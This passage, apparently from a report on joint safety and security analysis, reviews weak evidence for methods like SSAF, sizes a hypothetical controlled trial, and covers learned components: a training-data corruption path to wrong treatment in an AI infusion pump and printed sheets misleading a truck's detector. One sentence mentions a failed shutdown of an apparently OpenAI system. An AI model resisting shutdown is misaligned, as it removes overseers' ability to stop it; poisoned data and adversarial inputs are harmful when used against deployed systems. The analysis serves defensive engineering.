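For this test, Johnson took a list of hazards for infusion pumps and a list of threats from two different publications, labelled the entries by subject, and linked those with the same labels. One threat was linked to five hazards. The links revealed three interactions that the guidance containing the threats had not listed:

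- Malware could block access to patients' records, which might delay treatment.
- A badly configured sensor could make the pump work outside its normal conditions, so that an alarm failed.
- A low battery, a moderate hazard by itself, could give an attacker a way to disrupt many connected pumps.

This is useful evidence that comparing two finished lists can reveal something new. But only one person did the comparison, and that person had designed the method. There was also no control group with the same extra time, so two separate teams might have found the same three interactions with another afternoon. The study of mine vehicles has similar limitations.

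Researchers have also developed many combined analysis methods, and *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017) reviews some of them. A workshop like the one in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* can show whether experts consider a method sensible, but not whether using it would help them find more interactions.

The claim that joint work saves money also lacks support. Babeshko, Illiashenko and Di Giandomenico (2023) favour closer cooperation, but in *Towards Effective Safety and Cybersecurity Co-engineering in Critical Domains* they found no practical confirmation that it reduces effort or cost, and no practical guidelines for measuring its efficiency. Joint work could cost more at first, because the teams have to plan meetings and maintain links on top of their existing analyses.

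A rough calculation suggests why controlled trials are difficult. Suppose researchers hide 20 known interactions in the design of a truck and count how many each team finds. For a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of teams in each group is about

16 × (s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation of the scores within each group and d is the difference between the groups' average scores. If both are three interactions, the trial needs 16 teams per group, or 32 in all. With two safety engineers and two security engineers in each team, that makes 128 people, more than ten times the number at Johnson's workshop. A smaller trial could still detect a very large difference, and would be a considerable improvement on asking people whether they liked a method.

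### Remedies tried on learned components

SSAF has had one small trial on a system with AI. In 2019 Johnson and two student interns held two workshops on an infusion pump that was meant to use AI to support decisions and check for errors on hospital wards. One of the interns, Joseph Anderson, then linked attack paths to the hazards in the pump's safety case. One path began with somebody changing or corrupting the training data and ended with the patient receiving the wrong treatment.

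That link matters because both analyses can easily miss training data. Anderson followed SSAF only loosely, which suggests that a team can benefit from the basic idea without adopting the whole method. However, the full report is confidential and there was no comparison with separate teams, so an ordinary threat analysis might also have revealed the link.

Other remedies for learned components have even less evidence behind them. Pavlitska and colleagues did not compare their joint analysis with the work of separate teams. OpenAI shared alerts with its safety, security and research teams, but these could not make up for the failed shutdown in September.

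Applying Nigam and colleagues' translation to the truck's detector would require additional knowledge. The guide word "manipulation" might prompt a security engineer to consider a false update, but the engineer would also have to know that a printed sheet can mislead an unaltered detector. The labels on a hazard identify the component involved, here the detector, but the weakness may lie in pictures that a contractor labelled months earlier.

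Fixed meeting points are easier to adapt because the truck's data team can attend them. It could bring the detection threshold and the reason for it, the instructions given to the contractors, and test results for difficult cases such as crouching people. The teams would have to recheck their links for every new version of the detector. If rechecking takes longer than the few months between versions, the supplier will have to release less often, check only the links that a new version could affect, or install detectors that nobody has fully checked.
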